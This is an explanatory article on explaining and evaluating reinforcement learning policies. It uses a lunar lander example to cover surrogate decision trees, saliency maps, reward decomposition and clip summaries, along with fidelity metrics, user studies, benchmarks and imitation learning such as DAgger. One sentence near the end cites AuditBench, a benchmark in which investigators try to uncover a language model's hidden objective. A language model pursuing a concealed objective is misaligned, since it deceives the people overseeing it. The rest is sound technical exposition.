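# How to measure explanations of learned decision policies, and why no standard exists

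## What does it mean to explain a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet. Learned policies play video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, a calculation with many thousands of adjustable numbers. A person cannot find out why a robot turned left by reading those numbers.

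Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make such policies understandable to people. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace the growth of interest to an explainable AI programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, which started with systems that label data and later included agents that act. The methods they survey share an aim but little else. Some produce a small program, others a coloured picture or a few video clips. There is no agreed test of which methods succeed, and any such test has to start from what a policy is and what there is to explain about it.

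### A lander with four actions

*Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, is small enough that we can list every input and action. At each time step the agent receives the *state*, which consists of eight numbers: the lander's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle and angular velocity, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. The *policy* is whatever turns the eight numbers into an action.

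After every step the simulator returns a *reward*. It goes up as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and goes down as the lander tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine thrust subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An *episode* is one run, from the top of the screen until the lander crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and a return of at least 200 counts as a solution.

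Researchers often make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t onward is

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

At γ = 0.99, a landing bonus of 100 points a hundred steps ahead is worth about 37 points now. The value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Many training methods estimate Q-values, and several explanation methods use these estimates.

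A lander is low over the pad and falling fast. Its Q-values, invented for this example, are 140 for the main engine, 10 and 5 for the side engines, and −40 for doing nothing. The policy fires the main engine. What would count as explaining that choice?

### Readable policies and explanations after the fact

One approach is to use an *interpretable policy*, which people can read directly and which needs no separate explanation, such as a short list of rules. The alternative is to leave the network as it is and produce a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of it made after training. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" only for the property of the model and "explainability" only for the operation performed afterwards. Plenty of other work uses the two words interchangeably.

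A decision tree can be an interpretable policy or an explanation of another policy, depending on how it is used. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the lander is falling faster than some threshold, that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains such a tree to imitate a neural policy, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted to run the tree in place of the network because software can prove safety properties of a tree far more easily. The tree is then an interpretable policy, and it hardly matters whether it matches the old network as long as it lands the craft. If somebody keeps flying the network and offers the tree as a description of it, the tree is a *surrogate policy*, and every mismatch is an error in the explanation. Milani and colleagues caution that such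 an explanation still describes "the approximated model, not the original policy".

Surrogates can also be programs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that imitate a neural driver in a car-racing simulator. The acceleration program printed in the paper uses two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. Its whole rule is to aim for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line.

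A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered for a choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for game-playing agents by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changed. The maps highlight the patches that changed it a lot. For the lander, whose input is eight numbers rather than an image, the equivalent would be to disturb one number at a time.

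A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to another action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the real state but makes the policy choose a different action. In its example from Space Invaders, deleting one enemy from the picture changes the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

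Reward decomposition explains actions in terms of the agent's goals. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into meaningful parts and had the agent learn a separate Q-value for each, so that two actions can be compared part by part. They applied this to the same lander, with separate parts for crashing, landing, fuel and several kinds of guidance reward. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is now a ready-made version that gives the reward as four numbers.

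Finally, a summary shows the agent acting in a few selected clips. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) scores each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values and keeps the clips around the highest-scoring states. The low, fast-falling lander described above scores 180, while a lander high up with plenty of time to correct any mistake might score 2 and be left out. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids selecting near-identical moments.

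These methods have different *explanation targets*. A saliency map or a counterfactual concerns one action. HIGHLIGHTS concerns the agent's behaviour across many situations, and a surrogate tree is a claim about the whole policy. Reward decomposition relates an action to the goal. Other methods explain the learning process, for instance by finding the training experiences that most influenced the Q-values. The questions "why the main engine, just now?" and "can I trust this thing in a crosswind?" call for different explanations, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

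### What a sequence of decisions adds

Much of this toolkit comes from work on classifiers, which take one input and give one label. In their 2026 overview, *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that the early focus on such systems led researchers to neglect problems that appear only when decisions follow one another.

An action matters because of what happens later. Firing the lander's main engine loses 0.3 points a frame and may gain nothing at once, but it prevents a crash forty frames later. A saliency map could correctly mark vertical speed as the input behind the choice without showing that the burn prevents a crash. Baier and colleagues argue that feature attribution in general can identify the features behind an action without clarifying how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.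 Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactual states are not meant to explain long-term effects either. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that counterfactual explanation needs a new definition before it fits agents that act over time.

A subtler version of the problem arises in the network's output. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value combines how good the current state is with how good a particular action is in that state. Suppose that a change in altitude raises all four of the lander's Q-values by 20 points. A saliency map computed from one of those values would highlight altitude, even though the lander would still choose the same action.

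Reward decomposition is the method that deals most directly with later consequences, because Q-values already include expected future rewards. In the example, the main engine beat doing nothing by 180 points, which might break down into +85 for avoiding a crash, +80 for the landing bonus, +30 for lower speed, −10 for fuel and −5 for a slower approach. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. Because ten or more bars would be hard to take in, they also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The disadvantages here total 15 points, so avoiding a crash is enough by itself. The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in that set is necessary, which here means only fuel. This reduces the chart from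 five bars to two, which show that the burn avoids a crash but uses fuel.

This works only if the parts describe the agent's actual future. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that this can fail with an earlier training method, HRA, which updates each part as if the agent would pursue only that part from then on. In a small grid world, an HRA agent next to a treasure kept walking into a wall, because the value of the "gold" part included fetching the gold first and the value of the "treasure" part still included getting the treasure afterwards. Their method computes every part under the same overall best action, and they prove that the parts converge to the correct values in the table-based case.

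A second difference from classifiers is that the policy determines which states it meets. The lander's thrust now affects where it will be a second from now, whereas a photo classifier has no influence on the next photo. Let d(s, t) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when it follows its policy. Averaging d(s, t) over the T steps of an episode gives the expected share of time the agent spends in each state. The states it spends time in are the policy's *visited states*, and two policies for the same lander can have very different ones.

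Imitation suffers from this directly. Suppose a surrogate tree copies the network well on the states the network visits, but once lets the lander tilt too far. The lander is now in a state the network never reached, and the tree's training examples don't show how to recover. Verma and colleagues met this problem with a steering program that could drive into a wall. The neural driver never did, so recordings of it didn't show what to do there. Their remedy, also used in VIPER, is to let the imitator act, collect the states it reaches, look up what the network would do in them, and train again. Anyone who reports that a tree agrees with the network 95% of the time therefore also needs to say which states were tested.

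Learned policies also lack an answer key. A training photo of a robin comes with the label "robin", but no file lists the correct thrust for each of the lander's states, and there may be several good ways to land. When a surrogate learns from labelled examples, the labels are the network's own choices (Bastani and colleagues call the network the oracle), so a perfect score means perfect agreement with the network, including its mistakes. Some disagreements also matter more than others. A wrong thrust high above the pad has almost no effect, but in what Bastani and colleagues call critical states, one wrong action forfeits all the reward still to come, as when the pole falls over in the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart.

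### Computed scores, volunteers and real users

The usual starting point for judging an explanation of the lander is a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed for machine learning in general. They complained that evaluation mostly relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternative methods by how much of the real situation each one keeps.

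*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a *proxy measure*, a quantity that stands in for human understanding, such as the number of leaves in the lander's tree. It involves no people, and it is cheap and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the proxy, or when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Proxies are also hard to compare across kinds of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples), and the same problem arises when comparing a tree with seven leaves to a summary with seven clips.

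*Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people on simplified tasks, so lay volunteers can take part. In forward simulation, a volunteer sees a state and an explanation and predicts the policy's action. The right answer is whatever the policy does, even when the policy is wrong, so scoring doesn't require the missing answer key. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer names a change that would produce a different action. A simpler option is to show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better, but this measures their opinion of the explanations rather than what they can do with them.

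*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation on the real task with the people who do it, such as engineers deciding whether to release a flight controller or doctors using a treatment recommender. It directly measures whether the explanation helps in practice, but it is the most expensive kind of evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans would help with the same task. They wanted real tasks to shape the simplified ones, and results from human studies to determine which proxies can be trusted.

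### Following one action and grasping the whole

Proxies for readability are usually based on *simulatability*, a person's ability to carry out the model's calculation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which he takes to mean stepping through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He notes that for some models this involves two separate requirements, one on the model's total size and the other on the amount of computation needed for a single prediction.

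Decision trees best show the gap between following one decision and understanding the whole policy. In a balanced tree with ten levels of tests, anyone can work out the lander's next action by hand with ten comparisons, but reading the whole policy means going through 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves. Another level adds only one comparison to each decision but roughly doubles the size of the tree. So a claim that a tree is "simulatable" could be true for a user who wants to check one decision and false for one who wants to know what the lander will do in general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for VIPER's trees, saying that one can always trace the rules that led to an action but that a human could not compute a deep tree.

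Lipton concludes that no model family is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also names a separate requirement, decomposability, which means that each input and each part of the model must make sense by itself. Even a small tree for the lander has trouble meeting this requirement because, according to Gymnasium's documentation, the units of the lander's eight inputs are inconsistent. A threshold on angular velocity, for example, is not in radians per second, though a reader may assume it is.

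Lipton wrote mainly about classifiers and set reinforcement learning aside. A policy poses a further difficulty that neither of his senses covers. Someone who can work out every thrust still can't predict where the lander will come down unless they also know how it moves in response over hundreds of steps.

### Fidelity, compactness, usefulness

The measures that researchers have proposed for explanations of policies fall into three families. One is *fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches the policy. An explanation can match what the policy does, as when a surrogate picks the same thrust, or what drives its choices, as when a saliency map marks the inputs that led to the decision. A surrogate can match the policy's actions but not what drives them, because two rules may agree on every visited state for different reasons. Fidelity is also distinct from return. A decision tree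 that lands safely by a different route than the network can earn 200 points and still describe the network poorly.

*Compactness* is how small or simple the explanation is by some count, such as leaves, depth or bytes. The count has to be stated because a tree's depth reflects the work needed to choose one action, while its number of leaves reflects the size of the whole tree.

*Usefulness* is what an explanation lets people do that they could not do without it, such as predicting the next action, picking the better of two agents, or noticing a fault. Scores on these tasks are *objective human measures*, unlike ratings of how helpful an explanation felt. They mean little without a *no-explanation baseline*, which is how well people do on the same task unaided.

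The lander shows that an explanation can be compact, faithful or useful without being all three. "Fire the main engine when falling fast" is a very compact policy, but it ignores tilt. A tree with fifty thousand leaves might copy the network almost perfectly and still be useless to anyone who has to read it. Five well-chosen clips of hard landings might help an engineer choose between two controllers, but they have no leaves to count and no predicted actions to check outside the moments they show.

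## Why has no common measure emerged?

Most papers that propose an explanation method never test it on people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed in 2022 (24%). Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs*, found them in 55 of 238 (23%). The two pools probably overlap, since Saulières drew on a later version of the Milani survey, which makes the agreement a little less impressive. Still, finding about the same share in a pool almost five times as large suggests that practice had not changed much by 2024, when Saulières's search ends.

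New methods appear quickly. The systematic search for Bekkemoen's 2023 review, *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, found 121 relevant studies in October 2021 and 183 nine months later. The final review covers 189 peer-reviewed studies. One of its five research questions was how researchers evaluate their methods, and an appendix lists each study's test environment and whether it included a user study.

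Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find that instead of testing explanations on people, researchers have an "overwhelming preference" for measuring fidelity and performance, which here means the agent's return. Return is a sensible measure for an interpretable policy, since a readable tree is useless if it crashes the lander. It doesn't measure the quality of a post-hoc explanation, because an explanation such as five HIGHLIGHTS clips leaves the lander's return unchanged. When researchers do recruit volunteers, Gyevnar and Towers add, they commonly ask how comprehensible or likeable an explanation is, and treat a good rating as a sign that the explanation works.

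The test environments vary just as much. Milani and colleagues found environments ranging from toy control problems to video games to real healthcare data. Nobody can rank two methods that were tested with different problems, agents and scores, even if both papers report excellent results. Few direct comparisons exist. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists four studies that compared several methods on the same task with the same users. Three of the four used Pac-Man, a simulated highway, or both.

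### Different targets

One reason is that the methods explain different things. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys, by Vouros, Milani and colleagues, and Saulières, and sorted the papers by what they explain. The questions in the table apply these categories to the lander.

| Explanation target | A question about the lander | Papers | Surveys with such a category |
|---|---|---|---|
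| One action | Why did it fire the main engine at this step? | 105 | 3 |
| A trajectory | Which moments decided this landing? | 11 | 1 |
| The whole policy | How does it choose in general? | 192 | 3 |
| The objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 | 1 |
| The learning process | How did training lead to this policy? | 17 | 1 |

Actions and whole policies make up 297 of the 328 entries. The other counts are low partly because trajectories, objectives and learning each have a category in only one of the three surveys. Rachum and colleagues also warn that some papers don't state their target explicitly, and that readers can disagree about which question a method mainly answers.

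The surveys disagree about how to classify methods. Milani and colleagues put VIPER's trees under "feature importance", together with saliency maps, because a tree shows which inputs lead to an action. Saulières classifies the same trees as explanations of the policy, arguing that a readable policy is the main product and the explanation of any single action follows from it. Milani and colleagues treat reward decomposition as an explanation of the learning process and the task, while Saulières treats it as an explanation of an action. Before scoring anything, anyone building a benchmark has to decide whether to compare VIPER with saliency maps or with HIGHLIGHTS, and the surveys support different choices.

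There may also be a target missing from the list. Rachum and colleagues argue in *BXRL* that none of the five covers a *behaviour*, by which they mean a pattern of actions that recurs across episodes. Their example is a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of queries with the same pop song. There is nothing to explain about any single choice, since the song is fine. Only the habit is a bug. They propose to define each behaviour as a function m that turns a policy into one number. For the lander, we could save 500 states in which the craft is upright and centred over the pad, and average the probability that the policy π gives to an unnecessary burst of the left engine:

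m(π) = (1/500) · Σ π(left engine | s)

Suppose m is 0.10 for a wasteful lander and 0.01 for another. Every explanation method then has the same task of explaining why m is so high for the wasteful lander. The definition specifies what to explain but not what form the explanation should take, and Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing explanations in user studies with objective scores. They implement no explanation method themselves, so the benefit for comparison is untested.

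### Different people asking

Even when everyone agrees on the target, the value of an explanation depends on who receives it. Developers want to find the cause of a failure, as Rachum and colleagues note in their paper on fixing bugs. End users care more about whether to trust the agent, and regulators about accountability. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation for debugging may help a researcher but do nothing to give end users the right level of trust, and they consider it counterproductive to try to satisfy everybody at once. Bekkemoen's review is organised partly around the questions such people ask, such as "how can I get the agent to do _?" Readers can't answer that question directly from a high fidelity score or a low leaf count.

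Some evidence suggests that the result depends on the audience. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, reports on a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Claudia Goldman presented an online study there in which more than 800 people experienced simulated automated driving with notifications about what the car was doing. Understanding and trust rose significantly among users over 60 who had a non-negative prior attitude to trust and some experience of automated driving features. Age, gender and experience with driver assistance could all affect the outcome. A benchmark that recruited only students might therefore score the same notifications quite differently.

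### Outputs that don't fit the same test

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, note a lack of tools for comparing even decision trees and programs. These should be easy to compare, because both are readable policies that choose actions anyone can check. Pictures, bar charts and video clips are harder to compare.

Tests with people don't avoid this problem, because although volunteers can examine any kind of output, their task still has to suit the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers point out that asking volunteers to predict the agent's next action doesn't test an explanation that includes the action. Asking them to name the agent's goal fails in the same way if the explanation describes the goal, and asking what change would alter the action fails for counterfactual explanations, which usually contain the answer.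 Whatever task the organisers choose, they will have to exclude some methods or let them score well because their explanations give away the answer.

A disagreement about what it means to understand something underlies this. Rachum and colleagues find an implicit answer in each common type of evaluation. In satisfaction ratings, people understand if enough of them feel that they do. In fidelity measures, understanding means having a simpler model with similar results, and in prediction tests, it means being able to predict the output. They propose that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who has watched the lander for an hour might predict its next thrust very well and have no idea why it crashes in a crosswind.

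The people judging explanations also often don't know what a good decision looks like. The evaluation group at Dagstuhl recalled move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which at first looked like a mistake but turned out to be brilliant and led to victory. If experts can misjudge a move in Go, which has known rules and a finite number of positions, they can also reject a correct explanation of a robot's good but unfamiliar manoeuvre.

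### Fields that worked apart

Researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics all explain agents that act over time, but have mostly done so separately. (Planning systems compute a course of action from a given model of the task, whereas reinforcement learning agents learn one from experience.) In the seminar report, Baier and colleagues describe how each field developed its own terms and solutions to specific problems.

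The participants split into groups by field, and each group answered the same questions, including which metrics matter. The planning group named trust, satisfaction, reduction of uncertainty, correctness and completeness. The robotics group wanted to measure whether an explanation is needed at a given moment. The reinforcement learning group listed properties such as faithfulness, stability and robustness, and said that these depend on the type of output. The cognitive scientists accepted seven metrics from the later version of the Milani survey, including fidelity, comprehensibility and cognitive load (the mental effort an explanation demands), but said each might be divided more finely. The lists overlap a good deal but differ by field.

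In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues say that this division helped each field to progress but hindered the transfer of ideas. They found no explanation method that could not, in principle, apply in the other fields. One example is model reconciliation, a planning technique that looks for and corrects the user's mistaken beliefs about the task or the robot. A person who believes that the lander's left engine pushes it to the left needs this kind of help, but very little work has applied the technique to reinforcement learning. Planning researchers were also justifying single actions by their contribution to the whole plan in the early 1990s, and saliency maps leave out that contribution. A reinforcement learning paper that compares its method only with others from the same field may miss the strongest alternatives.

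Baier and colleagues want a single taxonomy for all these fields, which would make such comparisons easier. But the fields' isolation from each other cannot be the main reason why no standard exists, because even reinforcement learning alone has no common measure. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning had few places to agree on one. When Kohler and colleagues set up their workshop in 2024, they could find only one earlier venue dedicated to the field.

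### One benchmark per type, or one per purpose

Milani and colleagues proposed two sorts of benchmark. A *type-based* benchmark compares explanations of one type, such as decision trees, in a fixed set of environments with common metrics. Where possible, these environments should have a known right answer. For example, the best policy for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, should be expressible as a tree, so organisers could check whether each method finds it. An *objective-based* benchmark compares explanations of any type that serve the same purpose, using measures such as how comprehensible and predictable they make the system.

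In a type-based benchmark for the lander, VIPER and a rival tree-learner might imitate the same network under the same limit on leaves, and their trees would be compared on return and on agreement with the network. In an objective-based benchmark, one group of engineers might see VIPER's tree, another HIGHLIGHTS clips and a third reward bars, and all three groups would predict which of two landers will crash in a crosswind.

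The type-based version is much easier to run, because its entries have the same form and their scores mean the same thing. It could establish which tree is best, but not whether to use a tree at all. The objective-based version addresses that question, but its organisers must choose a purpose and an audience, and their ranking may not hold for any other. Existing efforts divide along these lines. *XRL-Bench* (2024) covers only explainers that score the importance of parts of the state. EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues are planning, would admit any method and score it by how well a broken agent performs after repair.

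Milani and colleagues think both sorts need people in the evaluation. They knew of only one benchmark with a principled way to involve people, a competition on learning from human feedback that was unrelated to interpretability.

### Measuring interpretability without users

Kohler and colleagues disagree with this, or at least question whether it has to be true. For their workshop, InterpPol, they asked how researchers can "rigorously define and measure interpretability in policies, without user studies". They knew of attempts to quantify interpretability in machine learning generally, but of none specifically for reinforcement learning.

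There are good arguments for leaving users out, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation across explainable AI, collects them. User studies often depend on online crowd-work platforms, which raises ethical issues, and their results are "rarely replicable or even comparable". The most serious complaint is that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so user studies may penalise methods that describe the network more accurately. If the lander's network fires the main engine because of a quirk in how it treats horizontal position, volunteers will probably prefer a false explanation based on falling speed because it makes sense to them. Milani and colleagues similarly worry about plausible explanations that increase people's trust without reflecting how the agent decides.

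Gyevnar and Towers, by contrast, argue that researchers should evaluate explanations with humans because explanations are for humans. They accept that the wording of a question or the make-up of the group can shift people's ratings, so they propose scoring what people do instead. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) supports this approach. It found that how well users said they understood an explanation did not correlate with how accurately they identified the agent's goal. This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires, but not to stop testing explanations with users, since finding the mismatch required a user study.

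Much of the dispute goes away if we separate an explanation's fidelity to the network from how easily people can follow it. A computer can often check fidelity directly, while a volunteer who has never seen inside the network cannot judge it. Ease of following depends on the people reading the explanation, so counting leaves or lines cannot by itself establish whether a tree with thirty leaves is easier to follow than a ten-line program. Even Kohler and colleagues write that interpretability needs a user-centric approach.

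Researchers still disagree about how far proxies, once checked, can stand in for people. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with people to come first, but fewer than a quarter of the papers Saulières counted included user studies, so there is little to check the proxies against. The Dagstuhl group suggested a compromise in which one dedicated team collects a massive set of human data, or builds models of human users, and everyone else reuses them for rough evaluation. They compared this to ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photos that image-recognition researchers share. Reuse would cut the cost of each new test, but every later result would depend on the original participants and tasks, which matters if audiences differ as much as the driving study suggests.

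### Would a shared score help?

Milani and colleagues expect benchmarks, and competitions based on them, to speed up research by giving it scope and focus. Gyevnar and Towers think that even with objective measures, researchers will be unable to compare their results without standard benchmarks. They would like to see "grand challenges", perhaps a competition, that could do for this field what AlphaGo did for reinforcement learning.

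The evaluation group at Dagstuhl was more nervous. Under the heading "Avoiding Scoreboards", it warned that people could end up using an evaluation suite to maximise a number rather than to learn about the methods. The group believed this had already happened in other parts of AI and could be difficult to avoid.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks all trees that land with a return of at least 200 by their number of leaves. An entrant could improve a tree's rank by replacing the single action at each leaf with a set of formulas that weigh all eight inputs and pick the action with the highest total. Trees with linear models at their leaves already exist. The count might fall from sixty leaves to six, but the policy would be no easier to read.

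Rachum and colleagues cite a case from a neighbouring area. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, extends experiments in which investigators try to uncover a language model's hidden objective. Tools that scored well on their own often failed to help an AI agent that used them to investigate. This is evidence, though not proof, that scores for policy explanations could mislead in the same way. Most of the arguments on either side are only predictions. But without a shared score, authors can choose the environment, metric and baseline that make their method look best.

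The Dagstuhl group suggested guidelines for studies with people, such as registering the plan of an experiment in advance as psychologists do, and proposed a shared suite called the "xAI gym". It would supply a few standard environments, agents, explanation goals and evaluation methods, and let others add more. Its output would be a chart with several axes, one for each characteristic of a method. This makes it harder to optimize for a single score, but readers have to decide how much each characteristic matters. If the tree scores higher on fidelity and the clips are better at helping people spot faults, an engineer who has to approve the lander still needs to decide which matters more.

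## How faithful is a simple policy to the one it stands for?

An engineer who approves a neural network landing controller after reading a small decision tree that stands for it is judging the tree, so the approval applies to the network only as far as the two behave alike. Fidelity scores are meant to measure how closely they do, but the common ones can rank the same two simple policies in opposite orders, and all of them change with the states on which researchers compute them.

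### Matching actions, costly mistakes and lost return

Call the network's policy π and the surrogate σ. *Action agreement* is the share of test states in which both choose the same action:

agreement = (1/N) · Σ 1[σ(s) = π(s)]

The sum runs over N states, and 1[…] is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, credit this formula to Li, Siddique and Cao (2025). The formula suits tasks with a short list of actions. A robot joint's torque can be any number in a range, so two policies will almost never output exactly the same one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore reports the mean squared difference between the network's torques and the tree's, along with the return. If an explanation also predicts how good or risky an action is, those predictions need a separate score. *xSRL* (2024) reports one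 alongside action agreement.

Plain agreement treats every mismatch alike. *Weighted agreement* counts a mismatch for more when more is at stake. Bastani and colleagues start from the loss

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, σ(s))

where V and Q are the network's values. This is the return lost if the surrogate chooses one action and the network then takes over again. For the low, fast-falling lander, a surrogate that fires a side engine instead of the main one loses 130 or 135 points, and one that does nothing loses 180.

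We can weight each state by the largest possible loss there, V(s) minus the lowest Q-value. For a network that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select its clips. Suppose we test ten states, nine high above the pad with a weight of 2 each and one near the ground with a weight of 180. A surrogate that matches the network in every state except the one near the ground has 90% plain agreement but 9% weighted agreement (18 out of 198). A surrogate that matches it only near the ground has 10% plain agreement and 91% weighted agreement.

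The *return gap* is the difference between the returns that the two policies earn when each runs on its own. It can be very large even when agreement is high. In a 100-step episode where any wrong action is fatal and errors are independent, a surrogate that agrees with the network on 99% of steps finishes with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to agree on 99.95% of steps. In a task where the network often chooses between two equally good actions, a surrogate that agrees on only 70% of steps loses no return if it differs only in these ties.

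Which of these two surrogates is more faithful depends on what the engineer wants to know. The 70% surrogate is much better at predicting whether the craft will land, but it gets the next thrust wrong three times in ten.

### One tree, two agreement scores

The choice of test states can greatly change an agreement score. Suppose a tree matches the network on 99% of the upright states the network visits. The tree's first error tilts the lander, and the tree never matches the network in a tilted state. It scores 99% on recordings of the network's flights. If the tree flies the lander itself, it matches the network at step t only if it has made no error so far, which has probability 0.99^t. Its average agreement over 100 steps is then 63%.

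Weighted agreement has the same problem, because a test on upright states misses losses in tilted ones. The return gap doesn't require anyone to choose test states, because each policy visits its own. But once the two flights diverge, the return gap no longer compares the policies in the same situation. It also depends on where the flights start. A tree might match the network's return from calm starts but crash from gusty ones.

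### How single losses add up to the return gap

The weighted loss and the return gap are closely related. The *performance difference lemma* states that the return a surrogate gives up equals the sum of the losses from its actions, in the states that the surrogate itself visits. With R for expected return and T for the number of steps,

R(π) − R(σ) = Σ E[V(s_t) − Q(s_t, σ(s_t))], for t = 0 to T − 1

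Here s_t is the state at step t when the surrogate acts, E is the average over such episodes, and V and Q are again the network's values. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma for discounted rewards. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves this discounted version, in which the gap is the average loss multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and later states count for less in the average. At γ = 0.99, an average loss of half a point per state lowers the return by 50 points.

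To follow the proof, suppose the surrogate flies the first few steps and then hands over to the network. The expected return is the network's if the handover comes before the first step, and the surrogate's if it comes after the last. Each time we delay the handover by one step, the surrogate makes one more decision, and the expected return falls by exactly the loss from that decision. These losses add up to the whole gap between the two expected returns.

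For example, suppose the network would land with a return of 250. The tree differs from it at step 40, where its thrust loses 2 points, and at step 90, where it loses 15. The tree's return is then 233. A loss can also be negative, because the tree may happen to pick a better action than the network. If a third difference gains 20 points, the tree's return is 253, slightly more than the network's, even though the two now disagree at three steps instead of two.

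By the lemma, the network's Q-values give the right total only if we average over the surrogate's states, which recordings of the network leave out. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) states a version that averages over the network's states instead, but it uses the surrogate's Q-values, which normally can't be estimated without running the surrogate.

### Behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER

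Training methods for surrogates differ mainly in which states they use and how much weight they give each one. The simplest is *behaviour cloning*. A program records each state and action while the network flies, and the surrogate learns to predict the action from the state by supervised learning.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much worse a surrogate can perform than the network it imitates. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate errs on a share ε of the states the network visits, its total cost over T steps can exceed the network's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can raise the cost of every later step. For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the bound is 100, the most any episode can cost, so it guarantees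 nothing. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

Their alternative is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It is the remedy that Verma and colleagues used for the steering program that drove into walls:

1. Let the network act, and record the states and its actions.
2. Train a surrogate on all the records so far.
3. Let this surrogate act, and label each state it reaches with the action the network would take there.
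4. Add these records to the rest and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

The bound on the extra cost is now about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the network can always recover at a cost of 3, the bound in the example falls from 100 to about 3. If a single error can ruin the episode, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. In this bound, ε is now the error rate of the best available surrogate on the states collected in all the rounds, which may not be small if the surrogate is a ten-leaf tree.

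Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

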